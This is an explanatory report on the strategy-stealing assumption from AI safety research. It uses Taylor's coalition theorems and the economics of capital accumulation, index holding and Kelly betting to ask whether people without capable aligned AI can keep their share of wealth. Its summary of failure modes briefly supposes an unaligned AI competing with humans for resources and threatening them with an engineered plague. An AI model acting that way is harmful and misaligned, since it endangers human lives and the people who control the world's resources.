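# The strategy-stealing assumption for people without capable AI

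## What does the strategy-stealing assumption say, and what does it require?

The strategy-stealing assumption, an idea from AI safety research, holds that for any strategy a group can use to gain influence over the long-run future, a rival group of similar size with different goals has an analogous strategy that gains it about as much. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) introduced the idea with a simple case. Unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those of the humans around it, controls 1% of the world's resources, and humans control the other 99%. Humans might then hope to decide the use of at least 99% of the universe's resources. They could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If each group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, the humans together keep their 99%.

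Christiano had in mind humans who command aligned AI, meaning AI that does what its owners intend, and whose AI is as good as their competitors'. This report calls a person, firm or state in that position an AI-equipped actor. Most of the world consists of unassisted people, meaning persons, firms or states with no AI that is both aligned with them and as capable as their rivals' AI. Christiano's argument does not establish whether they too can keep their share, which is their fraction of total wealth or influence, not the absolute amount. That depends on which parts of his reasoning need the AI.

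The assumption is about what Christiano calls flexible influence, meaning resources or power whose holder can decide later what to use them for, such as money. He adds this condition because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run, while an AI that wants only paperclips (the stock example of a pointless goal) already does. Humans have no use for the paperclips, but they can copy the part of the AI's plan in which it earns money and buys land and computers, and leave open how they will use them.

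The name comes from game theory, where a strategy-stealing argument shows that in many symmetric two-player games the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make a harmless opening move and then use that strategy. Christiano's version keeps little of this argument beyond the appeal to symmetry, and "stealing" is not meant literally.

Christiano thinks the assumption might be true because the long-run outcome depends on which futures are physically possible and how much weight each set of preferences has. In his view, present decisions hardly change what is possible, since that depends mostly on distant stars, and a delay of some decades in reaching them is tiny compared with the billions of years over which astronomical events take place. So people today are mostly competing over weight, and preferences now get much of their weight from the resources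 of the people who hold them. Gathering resources is easy to copy, because an aligned AI can make money exactly as an unaligned one does and pay it into a different account. Other strategies are harder to copy. In a parliament with obscure rules, for example, a faction may find a manoeuvre that favours its own values and has no counterpart for anyone else's. The other members' only answer may then be to keep open, as a group, the option of setting up a different parliament.

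### Taylor's two theorems

The arithmetic behind the 99% comes from *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, an earlier post by the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor. In a unit-sum game, players compete for shares of a fixed total, so one side's gain is the others' loss. In Taylor's version, each of *n* players submits one action from a common set. Player *i* then receives a share *s*ᵢ of the total, which can depend on the players' actions and on a fact *x* about the environment that they may not know. No share is negative, and the shares add up to 1. The game is symmetric if players' names make no difference, so that two players who swap actions also swap shares. Players can form coalitions, and a coalition follows a policy, which is a rule (possibly a random one) for choosing its members' actions.

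Taylor proves that a coalition facing a group of *m* opponents can get an expected share of at least *k*/(*k* + 1) if it is at least *k* times as large as that group, for some whole number *k*. (Her *k* also counts the opponents' group, so her formula is (*k* − 1)/*k*.) This is her Theorem 2, and her proof goes as follows.

1. The coalition learns the opponents' policy.
2. It divides its members into *k* groups of *m* players each. Any remaining players can do as they like.
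3. Each group chooses its actions by the opponents' policy, independently of the other groups.
4. The game now contains *k* + 1 groups of equal size, all with the same policy. Because the game is symmetric, they all have the same expected share, whatever *x* turns out to be.
5. These *k* + 1 equal shares cannot add up to more than 1, so the opponents expect at most 1/(*k* + 1). The coalition gets the rest.

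With 99 groups against one, *k* is 99, so the opponent expects at most 1/100 and the coalition at least 99/100. A coalition three times the size of its opponents expects at least three quarters.

The coalition can do this without knowing *x*. It does not have to forecast which technology will succeed or which region will prosper, because the skill the opponents put into their policy works equally well for those who copy it. For unassisted people, this is the most promising feature of the argument, because someone who cannot out-think an AI might still do as well as the AI by doing what it does.

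However, the guarantee covers only the coalition's expected share. In a contest with a single winner, an expected share of 99/100 means a 99% chance that the winner belongs to the coalition. Each of the 99 groups has a 1% chance of getting everything and a 99% chance of getting nothing. Unless the members have agreed beforehand to divide the winnings, most of them get nothing even if the coalition wins.

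The guarantee also rises in steps. A coalition of 60 players against 40 is larger than its opponents but not twice as large, so *k* is 1 and Taylor's formula gives it only one half. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that no better guarantee is possible in general. In one example, five players each pick red or blue. Everyone in the larger colour group pays a dollar, and the smaller group divides the money equally. If two players team up and pick one colour each, they gain whatever the other three do. They collect $4 and pay $1 if the three all pick the same colour, and collect $1.50 and pay $1 if the three split two and one. If the payoffs are rescaled so that they are never negative and add up to 1, the three can get at most one half, although they are 60% of the players. Two of them can copy the pair, but the third has nobody to copy and ends up in the larger group, paying a dollar.

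In Theorem 1, Taylor constructs a symmetric game in which any coalition with more than half the players can expect almost everything, leaving the smaller side almost nothing. Each player names a whole number from 1 to a large number *K*. Those who named the most popular number divide the total equally, and the others get nothing. A majority coalition secretly picks a number at random and all its members name it, which is enough to make it the most popular. Each outsider has one chance in *K* of naming the same number, and the outsiders' combined expected share is at most 1/*K*. If *K* is 1,000, then 51 players out of 100 can expect at least 99.9% of the total, and the other 49 at most 0.1%.

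That is an existence proof about one artificial game, not a forecast. The 49 players fail because they do not know the number in time. With an informant in the majority, they could all name it too and would get their full 49%. Taylor remarks that a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, which makes the majority's secrecy implausible. Minorities also do well in many symmetric games. But Theorem 1 does rule out a general guarantee for minorities like the one for majorities, because it shows that no minority strategy is good in every symmetric game.

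### What the result requires

Theorem 2 works only if every player has the same available actions. Taylor notes that her basic set-up allows different players to have different sets of actions, but the copying proof does not, because each group has to carry out the opponents' policy as well as know it. People without AI often cannot do this. Suppose an AI-equipped investor's policy is to read every company filing in the world overnight and trade on the results in the morning. A pensioner can understand that policy completely and be unable to follow it. Once some actions are open to only one side, the groups in step 4 are no longer alike, so the proof can no longer use symmetry to show that they get equal shares.

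It also matters which side has the majority. Players in the game are interchangeable, so if size represents resources, a person with a hundred times a neighbour's wealth must count as a hundred players. Unassisted people may be most of humanity and still be the minority by this measure. Suppose they hold 30% of resources and AI-equipped actors hold 70%. If the AI-equipped actors work as a bloc, Taylor's theorems guarantee the 30% nothing, even if both sides have exactly the same actions. If the AI-equipped actors act separately, each following the same policy, the symmetry argument applies again, and unassisted people who could follow that policy would expect their 30%. So much depends on whether the stronger side coordinates, separately from how capable its AI is.

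Christiano accepts this limit. A majority can copy a minority's strategies, he writes, but not the other way around. His example is a preference for working with people who share one's values, which is more useful the more such people there are. He also thinks that in practice a large coalition of humans would not have to rely on copying, because a majority can stop a minority from doing something bad. This helps humans if they hold 99% of the world's resources and unaligned AI holds 1%, but if unassisted people hold the smaller share, their rivals are the ones who can stop others.

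Two more conditions are easy to overlook. The copiers must know their opponents' policy and, as Taylor points out, must work out what that policy would mean in their own circumstances. The total must also stay the same whatever the players do, which excludes contests where one side can threaten to destroy what both sides want.

### Eleven ways to fail

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He thinks AI alignment is the most important. If people can build smart AI but cannot make it work for them, building it is a good strategy only for someone who shares its goals. Values may also drift over the generations, as they would have for a 16th-century noble with very specific wishes for the future. Institutions may follow their own agendas, and some agendas may make institutions more effective than others do. Human bodies are fragile, so an AI whose only goal is making paperclips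 can threaten people with an engineered plague and face no equivalent threat. People can be manipulated, so an attacker can redirect an aligned AI by changing what its owner wants. Some values may be easier to persuade people of than others. People who hold 1% of resources might threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. Reckless actors can use productive but dangerous strategies that cautious ones avoid. Actors with simple, explicit values may find it easier to form coalitions. If many civilisations like ours exist inside simulations, the best strategy could change in ways Christiano finds hard to assess. Finally, people care about more than the long-run future, and the resources they use for the present do not add to their later influence.

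To illustrate the last item, suppose unaligned AI has 1% of resources and spends all of it on future influence, while humans have 99% and spend a tenth of theirs. The AI then spends 1 unit for every 9.9 that humans spend, and ends up with about 9% of the influence, nine times its original share, without doing anything humans couldn't copy. Christiano treats this as a one-time advantage, which a majority might even recover by taxing savers.

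He concludes that the assumption is not really true, but is "a good enough approximation that we can basically act as if it's true". One can then study each way it fails as a separate risk. He meant it as a premise for arguments about AI design, which would show that if strategy-stealing holds, people who build a given kind of AI will be all right.

Wei Dai, who wrote many of the objections in the comments under Christiano's post, thought this too generous. People can fail to copy a complex or subtle strategy because they don't understand it. Without a detailed account of how copying would overcome this problem, Dai saw no justification for assuming by default that it succeeds. Christiano answered that the humans in his argument would have an AI whose judgement of which resources are worth having reflects everything that unaligned AIs know on the subject. That may or may not resolve Dai's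 worry about actors with such an AI, but the objection still applies to unassisted people, who by definition don't have one.

### Who lacks capable AI at the end of 2026

Over a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). OpenAI alone announced more than a billion active users in July, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used AI in the first quarter, with 26 economies above 30%. By the second quarter the figure was 18.8%, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng's *微软报告* ("Microsoft report", 2026). The average was 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South, and the gap was growing.

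On these figures, more than four in five working-age people do not use AI. But the number of users is a poor guide to the number of AI-equipped actors, because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as a user. To copy a rival's strategy, a person needs AI that can do what the rival's AI does, at the same time and on the person's own behalf. People can fall short of that by having no AI, weaker AI, AI that arrives later, or AI that serves someone else.

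Poverty is the main reason some people have no AI at all. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics for using AI (electricity, an internet connection and a computing device). In some of the least developed countries of Sub-Saharan Africa and Asia, fewer than one in ten people of working age use it. Language also affects use. Countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, use AI less than their incomes and internet access would suggest. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* adds weak data, skills, management and institutions as obstacles. People without AI can't use any strategy that needs it at any step.

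In rich countries, the more common problem is having weaker AI, in either quality or quantity. The strongest models are often unreleased or open only to selected users. The United Nations panel found that leading developers had begun to hold back models that exceed the developers' own risk thresholds, and it expects national security concerns to limit access to the most powerful systems. Quantity depends on money. A shopkeeper and an investment bank may have the same model, but the shopkeeper asks it a few questions in the evening while the bank can run thousands of copies day and night. Countries also have very unequal amounts of computing power. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%.

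With later AI, people get the same capability as their rivals, but months or years after them. Taylor's game doesn't model this delay, because each player acts once and nobody acts late. In a real contest, how much a delay hurts the latecomers depends on what their rivals can take in the meantime and whether they can keep it. If the delay happens once, the latecomers lose part of their share and can hold on to the rest, but if it recurs with every new generation of models, they keep losing share.

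The fourth lack is the hardest to notice, because the people affected do use a capable model, but somebody else controls it. The panel warns that countries which depend on foreign models, cloud services and data pipelines may gain access to AI but lose practical control over its standards, safeguards and fit with local needs. It also mentions that a supplier able to withdraw computing support has coercive power. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, help to some extent because sensitive data can stay in the country and the producer cannot revoke access. Users can adapt such a model but cannot reproduce it, and they still need the hardware to run it.

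This resembles Christiano's alignment failure, except that the AI may be perfectly aligned with its actual owner. Someone can also lack several of these things at once. A finance ministry in a poor country might rent last year's model from a foreign company, pay for a few hundred queries a day, and negotiate a loan with a bank that uses a newer model from the same company.

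## When does a share of wealth today become a share of influence later?

In Taylor's game, each player acts once and then collects a share. In reality, wealth has to last for decades before it can affect the long-run future, and meanwhile its owner may spend it, lose it or leave it to someone with other plans. Christiano took up this problem in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014), five years before he wrote about strategy-stealing. He sets out a deliberately simple model of how wealth carries over from one year to the next, explains why the model has been wrong so far, and argues that AI could make it accurate.

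### Christiano's model of 2014

In the model, people make next year's resources mostly out of this year's, and whoever controls this year's resources controls what they produce. If every group reinvests everything, they all grow at the same rate, so a group that owns 1% of the world's resources keeps its 1% as the world gets richer. Groups that spend some of their resources lose share to those that don't, until very patient owners hold almost everything and the shares stop changing.

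Christiano is more interested in which values wealth serves than in who owns it. If a grandmother saves money to protect forests and her grandson spends it on cars, the money no longer serves her values. So a share of wealth becomes a share of later influence only if the wealth grows as fast as other people's and its future owners keep using it for the same ends.

History doesn't look like this. Christiano thinks this is mostly because people are the most important resource, and nobody who is rich today can control the next generation. If 1% of people hold some set of values now, their children may not share them. Owners die, and the managers who take over want slightly different things. Governments tax or confiscate large fortunes. And owning 1% of the world's capital brings in only about 0.3% of the world's yearly income, because capital earns about 30% of that income and workers earn the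 rest as wages. The owner's share therefore shrinks unless they can also get hold of 1% of all wages.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Trammell and the podcast host Patel give a further reason. They argue that in the past, accumulating capital made it less profitable. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer. As the rich bought more machines, each new one earned less, and the workers who could operate them earned more. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that machines have been poor substitutes for labour, at least in the United States.

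People with little capital have been able to live on wages and save part of them, and to vote for taxes on the rich. They have also benefited when heirs wasted great fortunes. Christiano expects machine labour to remove most of these advantages.

Christiano imagines that cheap AI has pushed human wages below what a person needs to live. Someone with 1% of the world's resources then owns about 1% of the machines that do the work, and receives about 1% of the income from both labour and capital. Owners can probably decide, eventually, what values their machines have. A machine manager can share its owner's aims exactly and, once technology is stable, keep working indefinitely, so the owner's death matters much less. If machines gain political representation and 1% of them share a person's values, Christiano sees no particular reason why redistribution should weaken those values. He calls the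 result a "crystallization of influence" and finds it plausible, though far from certain.

He also answers the objection that no owner captures everything an investment produces. Losses that benefit nobody only lower growth for everyone. If the world grows 2% a year and accidents destroy 1%, real growth is 1%. If somebody else gains what the owner loses, the owner can buy a proportional stake in whatever gains it.

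Much of this doesn't apply to unassisted people. By definition, they lack a capable, aligned AI that could manage their wealth with exactly their values, so it still passes to human heirs, whose values may differ. Also, someone with 1% of all capital earns 1% of the income from machine labour only if they own 1% of the machines, and someone whose wealth is in a house or a savings account does not. Machine labour could therefore make the model accurate for actors with AI, while everyone else keeps losing share in the same ways as before and no longer has wages to make up for it.

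### The arithmetic of shares

Suppose one group's wealth grows by *g*₁ a year and another's by *g*₂. After *t* years, the ratio of the first fortune to the second is

starting ratio × ((1 + *g*₁)/(1 + *g*₂))ᵗ.

If one group's wealth grows 5% a year and the other's grows 7%, the second factor after 50 years is (1.05/1.07)⁵⁰, or about 0.39, so the slower group keeps about 39% of its relative position. The return gap is the difference in yearly growth, which here is two percentage points. With a gap of half a point (6.5% against 7%), the slower group would keep about 79%.

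After 50 years of growth at 5% a year, the slower group is more than 11 times as rich as when it started, while its rivals are 29 times as rich. People in the slower group who look only at their own accounts would not notice that they were falling behind.

The smaller the group's initial share of total wealth, the larger the fraction of that share it loses. If unassisted people start with 30% of all wealth, the same gap reduces their share to about 14%. A group that starts with 1% ends with 0.39%, while one that starts with 90% still has 78%.

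Growth is not the same as the return on investments. If a household has wealth *W*, earns a return *r*, takes home wages *w* and spends *c*, its wealth grows at the rate

*g* = *r* + (*w* − *c*)/*W*.

This is why spending lowers a family's share of wealth even when returns are equal. Suppose a family copies its rivals' portfolio exactly and earns the same 7%, but spends all its wages plus 2% of its wealth each year. Its wealth then grows at 5%, and it ends up with the same 39%.

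Living costs take up a much larger share of small fortunes. Someone without wages who starts with wealth *W*, earns a return *r* and spends a fixed sum *c* at the end of each year has (*W* − *c*/*r*)(1 + *r*)ᵗ + *c*/*r* after *t* years. In the long run, this is almost the same as giving away *c*/*r* on the first day and reinvesting the rest. With living costs of $70,000 and a return of 7%, *c*/*r* is $1 million. A billionaire who spends this much keeps 99.9% of their position relative to a rival who spends nothing. Someone with $10 million keeps 90%, and someone with $2 million keeps half. Someone with $1 million can live on the returns for ever, but their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards zero, and anyone with less eventually runs out of money.

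Christiano later remarked that spending on the present reduces a group's influence only once. This is true for the billionaire, but not for people whose spending rises in step with their wealth, because they lose a little more influence every year. The remark is irrelevant to people whose returns don't cover their needs.

### When inequality stops widening

Trammell and Patel ask what happens to inequality under full automation, meaning that capital is plentiful and machines can produce every good and service or a close substitute for it. They say inequality stops widening if everyone pays the same tax rate, saves the same fraction of income, earns the same return and suffers no shocks to their wealth. Everyone's wealth then grows at the same rate once wages no longer matter.

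If they held, unassisted people would keep their share, and the strategy-stealing assumption would be true for them. But that share would be whatever they owned when wages stopped mattering. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. They suggest that incomes might settle at around 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

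About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, so keeping their share of wealth would leave them with nothing. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no stocks. In 2023, the richest 1% of households owned 54% of the publicly traded stock held by American households, the next 9% owned 39%, the next 40% owned 6%, and the poorer half owned 1%. The average household in the top 1% therefore had about 2,700 times as much stock as the average household in the poorer half.

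Real estate, mostly people's own homes, makes up about half of that poorer half's wealth. Trammell and Patel think a cheap house is almost the worst asset to own in an automated economy, because nobody needs it to make computers, robots or energy, and the very rich won't want it either. Most of its value is in the building or in being near other people, and very little is in the land. The median American house costs $411,000, which is enough to buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

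Trammell and Patel don't expect all four conditions to hold. The rich tend to earn higher returns, partly because some investments, such as fast-growing private companies, are closed to small investors. The rich also save more. Trammell and Patel doubt that this is mainly because the poor have to spend so much on necessities, since people with higher incomes save more at every level of the income scale. In the long run, anyone who persistently saves more than others, for any reason, will grow richer relative to them.

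Patel later discussed this with Trammell and Imas, Google DeepMind's director of AGI economics, in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*. Trammell argued that people who never tire of what capital can buy will save the most and end up with most of the wealth. Imas replied that great industrialists have usually wanted admiration, and have spent their money on libraries and other things that bring it. Trammell answered that people who want to pile up wealth without limit have always existed, but haven't taken over the economy because their children squandered the money or their foundations spent it.

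Whether that continues depends largely on inheritance. At present a family that loses everything can start again, because its children can work. Under full automation, Trammell and Patel write, a child's wealth depends on how much the parents have per child and how much of it they pass on. One spendthrift generation could ruin a family for good. They expect rich families to guard against this with trusts that leave money to descendants without letting them spend it quickly. In the United States, charitable foundations generally have to spend at least 5% of their assets a year, but that would hardly slow their growth if returns were several times as high. A family without AI can copy the strategy by setting up its own trust, but the legal fees aren't worth paying for savings of a few thousand dollars.

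Risk matters too, because the growth rates in the formula are compound rates. An investment that each year either gains 50% or loses 40%, with equal probability, gains 5% a year on average, but one good year and one bad year turn $100 into $90. Trammell and Patel point to the Kelly rule, which is to take the amount of risk that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. If everyone saves equally and has the same opportunities, the people who roughly follow this rule will almost certainly own nearly everything in the end. People who only want to keep their share have no reason to take more risk than this, but Trammell and Patel recommend it to people who are far behind and want to catch up, while warning that it will probably bankrupt them.

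### Does income from work disappear?

How much of this matters depends on the share of income that goes to wages. American workers received 52.8% of income in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). Their share was between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026), with a peak of 66.2% at the end of 1960 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). By a different measure, employees received 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter (International Business Times, *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, 2026). If owners receive all the income that workers don't, the 52.8% figure means that 1% of American capital now brings in about 0.47% of income, well above Christiano's 0.3%.

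AI probably has little to do with the fall in labour's share so far. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, the record low came before the AI boom had really begun, and the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr, in a speech covered by Reuters, sees "relatively little displacement" of workers. Part of the fall may arise because statisticians count some of what business owners earn by their own work as income from capital, a possibility mentioned in Marginal Revolution's *The Labor Share Fell. So What?* (2026). *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation would raise average wages even as it lowered labour's share, and would make wealth more unequal because so few people own much capital.

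Several economists doubt that workers' share of income will go to zero. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds only two ways it could. Machines might become perfect substitutes for people, leaving no task for which it makes sense to hire a human. Or people might keep some useful work while capital grows without limit and earns vastly more than they do. The second way requires that, however many machines already exist, the next one earns more than its loss in value plus the return savers want for waiting. AI hardware may lose 30% of its value a year because better hardware replaces it, and savers might want 3%, so new machines would have to return more than 33% a year forever. If the return drops below that, capital stops accumulating and workers keep part of the income. Albrecht thinks capital's share could well rise to 50%, 60% or even 70% and stay there.

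In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi thinks this misses the point, because Albrecht asks how easily machines can replace workers in a scenario where they have already done so. Zvi accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but he doubts the premises, especially that humans will keep owning most of the capital and that anyone will respect their property rights.

Imas's doubts are about what people will want to buy. In one of his experiments, people offered much more for an art print by a human than for one by an AI when only one copy existed. When there were 500 copies, they offered much less for the human print and the same as before for the AI print. He infers that people pay for a connection with a particular person. A doctor might then keep a job telling patients their diagnosis after AI has taken over the rest of the work. Trammell answers by imagining a Mongolian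 in the distant past who tries to predict the effects of automation. This person might expect that everyone will one day have enough horses, yurts and yogurt and will spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented thousands of other things to buy, and singers still get a negligible part of spending. Trammell expects the same to happen again but concedes that it could go either way, and Imas says nobody has the data to settle it.

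A family's share of total income can fall even while its pay rises. If labour's share of income falls from 52.8% to 30%, as it could by the end of Albrecht's milder scenario, a family that lives on wages alone and keeps the same share of all wages loses 43% of its share of total income. Trammell and Patel themselves say that wages could be very high under full automation.

### One household

A hypothetical household earns $63,000 a year after tax and spends $60,000. It has $50,000 in a stock fund and a $200,000 house with no mortgage, which saves it $10,000 a year in rent. Someone else has put another $250,000 into the same stocks and never touches it. Stocks return 7% a year and house prices rise 2%, both after inflation.

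The house returns 7% a year, the same as the fund, with 2% coming from its rising price and 5% from saved rent. But the household uses up the 5% by living there. In the first year its wealth grows by $10,500, or 4.2%, while the untouched money grows by 7%. Of that $10,500, $3,500 comes from the fund, $4,000 from the house and $3,000 from wages. After 30 years on the same terms, the household has about $1.03 million and the untouched money has grown to $1.9 million, so the household has kept 54% of its relative position. Without the savings from wages, it would have kept 39%.

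If the wages instead stop at the outset, the fund doesn't cover even one year's expenses. The household could sell the house at full price, rent a similar one and live on the $250,000, but spending $70,000 a year, it would run out of money in the fifth year.

Much higher returns would keep the household solvent. Trammell argues that an economy productive enough to automate most work would probably also have high returns on capital or rapidly falling prices, so small savings would buy a lot. At a return of 30%, the $250,000 brings in $75,000 a year. The household can pay its bills and save $5,000, so its wealth grows by 2% that year, while untouched money grows by 30%. In the long run it keeps about 7% of its relative position. It can always meet its basic needs, but its wealth gives it almost no influence. This assumes it sold the house while people still wanted such houses. With only the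 fund, it would have $15,000 a year.

This household could preserve some of what it has by copying other investors. It can hold the same stocks as richer investors, reinvest the dividends and perhaps get the same return through index holding, which means owning every asset in proportion to its market value. It can also copy better-informed owners by swapping its house for stocks. The swap gains nothing as long as the house earns 7% in price growth and saved rent, because the household would then have to pay rent out of its stock returns. Swapping helps only if the house is about to start earning less than stocks, and by the time the household sees others selling, the price may already have dropped.

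The household earns wages, whereas the rival's income comes from machines. The household can copy that only by buying machines with money saved from its wages. It also can't save as large a share of its income as the rival, because it has to pay for food and the rival's fortune has no living expenses.

Someone else could pay for the food, though. If the state gave the household $60,000 a year after its wages stopped, the fund could go on growing at 7%, and that part of its wealth would keep its position. Trammell and Patel want to fund redistribution with a progressive worldwide tax on capital. Albrecht objects that savers would then save less, which would leave workers with less capital to use and push down wages for as long as wages still mattered.

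*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares a basic income funded by taxing capital with universal basic capital, which gives people the capital itself. Both can spread income equally, but a basic income leaves ownership as unequal as before. The payment also has to rise with total income from capital, and the paper predicts that owners would lobby for it to rise more slowly. If they succeeded while living costs kept rising, the household would have to sell some of its stocks each year to make up the difference.

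## Can someone who owns the whole market keep pace with AI-equipped investors?

Suppose for now that anyone can buy any asset, including debt, at its market price. An index holder can then own the same fraction of everything, say a millionth of every company, bond and building. When the total value grows by 10%, so does the holding, which remains a millionth of the total. The index holder doesn't need to research any company to keep that fraction, and a rival whose AI reads every company report overnight can't reduce it as long as the index holder doesn't trade.

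*The Arithmetic of Active Management* (Sharpe, 1991) shows that, before costs, the average actively managed dollar earns exactly what the average passive dollar earns. Passive investors own a proportional slice of the market. Active investors, who choose which stocks to hold, together own the rest, which must therefore be a proportional slice too. After costs, the average actively managed dollar earns less because active managers spend more.

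AI-equipped investors can beat the market only at the expense of other people who trade. Suppose the whole market is worth $1,000 and index holders own $400 of it. The market rises 10%, so index holders now have $440 and active investors have $660. Half the active money belonged to AI-equipped investors, who earned 13% and turned their $300 into $339. That leaves $321 for the other active investors, who also started with $300 and so earned only 7%.

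Taylor's theorems give a minority no guarantee this strong. In her game with the secret number, outsiders lose because they don't know which number the majority will name. The game gives them no way to cover every number, but an investor can hold a share of the whole market as long as the majority lets outsiders buy and respects what they own.

### A betting market with an index holder

*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) mathematically models how wealth moves between better- and worse-informed traders. People bet on a yes-or-no event by buying tickets that pay $1 if it happens. A ticket price of 55 cents corresponds to a market probability of 0.55, and a ticket that pays $1 if the event does not happen then costs 45 cents. The same people bet on many such events, one after another.

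They all follow the Kelly rule, so each bets the fraction of their wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run. Betting everything whenever the odds are good gives the highest average winnings, but a single loss then wipes out the bettor. Someone who always bets a few dollars is safe and gains almost nothing. If a bettor believes the chance is *q* and a ticket costs *p*, with *q* higher than *p*, the right fraction is

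(*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*).

If *q* is lower than *p*, the bettor should instead bet (*p* − *q*)/*p* of their wealth against the event.

If the event happens, each dollar spent on tickets earns a profit of (1 − *p*)/*p*. A bettor who staked the Kelly fraction therefore gains (*q* − *p*)/*p* of their wealth and ends the round with *q*/*p* times what they had. If the event does not happen, they lose the stake and keep (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) of their wealth. In both cases, and also for people who bet against the event, a round multiplies each bettor's wealth by the probability they gave the actual outcome, divided by that outcome's price.

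The price settles where bets for and against balance. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that this price equals the wealth-weighted average of the bettors' beliefs. An index holder accepts the price as the true chance, so their Kelly bet is zero. They therefore have no effect on the price, and their wealth does not change.

Suppose two traders and an index holder have $100 each, and the true chance of the event is 0.6 in every round. One trader believes the chance is 0.6, and the other believes it is 0.5. The traders are equally rich, so the first price is halfway between their beliefs, at 0.55.

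| | Bet in the first round | Wealth if the event happens | Wealth if it does not | Average growth per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better-informed trader (0.6) | $11.11 for | $109.09 | $88.89 | +0.5% |
| Worse-informed trader (0.5) | $9.09 against | $90.91 | $111.11 | −1.5% |
| Index holder | none | $100 | $100 | 0 |

The growth rates compound. The better-informed trader gains on the worse-informed one by about 2% a round, even when the price changes, because both traders' returns are divided by the same price. If the event happens 60 times in 100 rounds, the better-informed trader ends up with about $176 and the worse-informed one with about $24. The index holder still has exactly $100, a third of the total.

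However, that third may give the index holder less influence than it did at the start. The index holder used to face two rivals with a third each, but now faces one with nearly 60%, and Taylor's theorems guarantee nothing against a rival with a majority.

The losing trader in this example makes a mistake that is small by ordinary standards, believing 0.5 when the truth is 0.6, yet loses three quarters of their wealth in 100 rounds. Betting more cautiously helps only partly. If the worse-informed trader bets half of what the Kelly rule prescribes, they still lose about 0.7% on average in the first round. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that halving the bet is equivalent to averaging one's own belief with the market price. They add that, in theory, a rational trader among other rational traders should accept the price outright, because it is at least as informative as any one trader's belief.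 An unassisted person who suspects that an AI is on the other side of the trade has even more reason to accept the price.

In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) prove a related result for whole economies. In complete markets, where people can trade on every possible outcome, only patience and beliefs determine whose share of consumption vanishes in the long run. Patience matters because it determines how much people save. In incomplete markets, the result can fail, and people with more accurate beliefs don't necessarily win.

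### When other people borrow

AI-equipped investors may borrow to own more than they could otherwise afford. A company worth $100 million, for example, might be financed by $60 million in shares and $40 million in debt at 4% interest. If the business earns 10% in a year, the lenders get $1.6 million and the shareholders get $8.4 million, a return of 14%. If the business loses 10%, the lenders still get $1.6 million and the shareholders lose $11.6 million, or 19%. Someone who owns 1% of the shares and 1% of the debt gains or loses 10%, like the company as a whole, because borrowing moves money between borrowers and lenders, and index holders are on both sides.

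Over long periods, borrowers can still grow richer than index holders. Suppose an asset returns *μ* more than cash on average, and its yearly returns have a standard deviation (or volatility) of *σ*. Someone who holds *L* times their own wealth in this asset outgrows cash by roughly

*Lμ* − *L*²*σ*²/2

a year. The best value of *L* is *μ*/*σ*², which is the Kelly rule for investments. If stocks return 5 points more than cash with a volatility of 16%, the best *L* is about 2. The borrower then outgrows cash by 4.9% a year, against 3.7% for someone who owns the stocks without borrowing. After 50 years, the borrower will typically be about 1.8 times as rich as the other investor, if they started equal.

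The index holder's share of total wealth does not fall, because the borrower gains at the expense of the lenders, who earn only the return on cash. The previous section's arithmetic of return gaps divided the world into two groups, so one group's gain in share had to be the other's loss. With lenders as a third group, an index holder can earn less than the most successful investors and still keep the same share of total wealth. But people who keep their savings in a bank account are lenders, so their share falls.

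Because the second term of the formula grows with the square of *L*, too much borrowing is worse than none. At twice the Kelly amount, the investor's wealth grows no faster than cash, and beyond that it grows more slowly. The hedge fund Situational Awareness ran into this danger in 2026. (A hedge fund is a private investment fund that can borrow heavily and bet on falling prices.) Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, launched it in July 2024, a month after publishing an essay about the coming of superintelligence. The fund had $45 billion in assets at its peak in July 2026 and reportedly used leverage of up to 400%, according to CNBC (Son 2026, *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*).

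That month AI stocks fell, and the fund's lenders demanded more collateral. The fund sold most of its publicly traded stocks to Citadel, a hedge fund, at a discount. Semafor compared the affair to the 2021 collapse of Archegos, another investment firm with concentrated bets and large debts. Situational Awareness lost 65% after fees in the third quarter, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. For the year through September, it was still up 88.5%.

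Both figures are correct, because the fund had gained 439% in the first half of the year. People who invested in January did far better than any index holder, but those who joined at the beginning of July needed a gain of 186% to get their money back.

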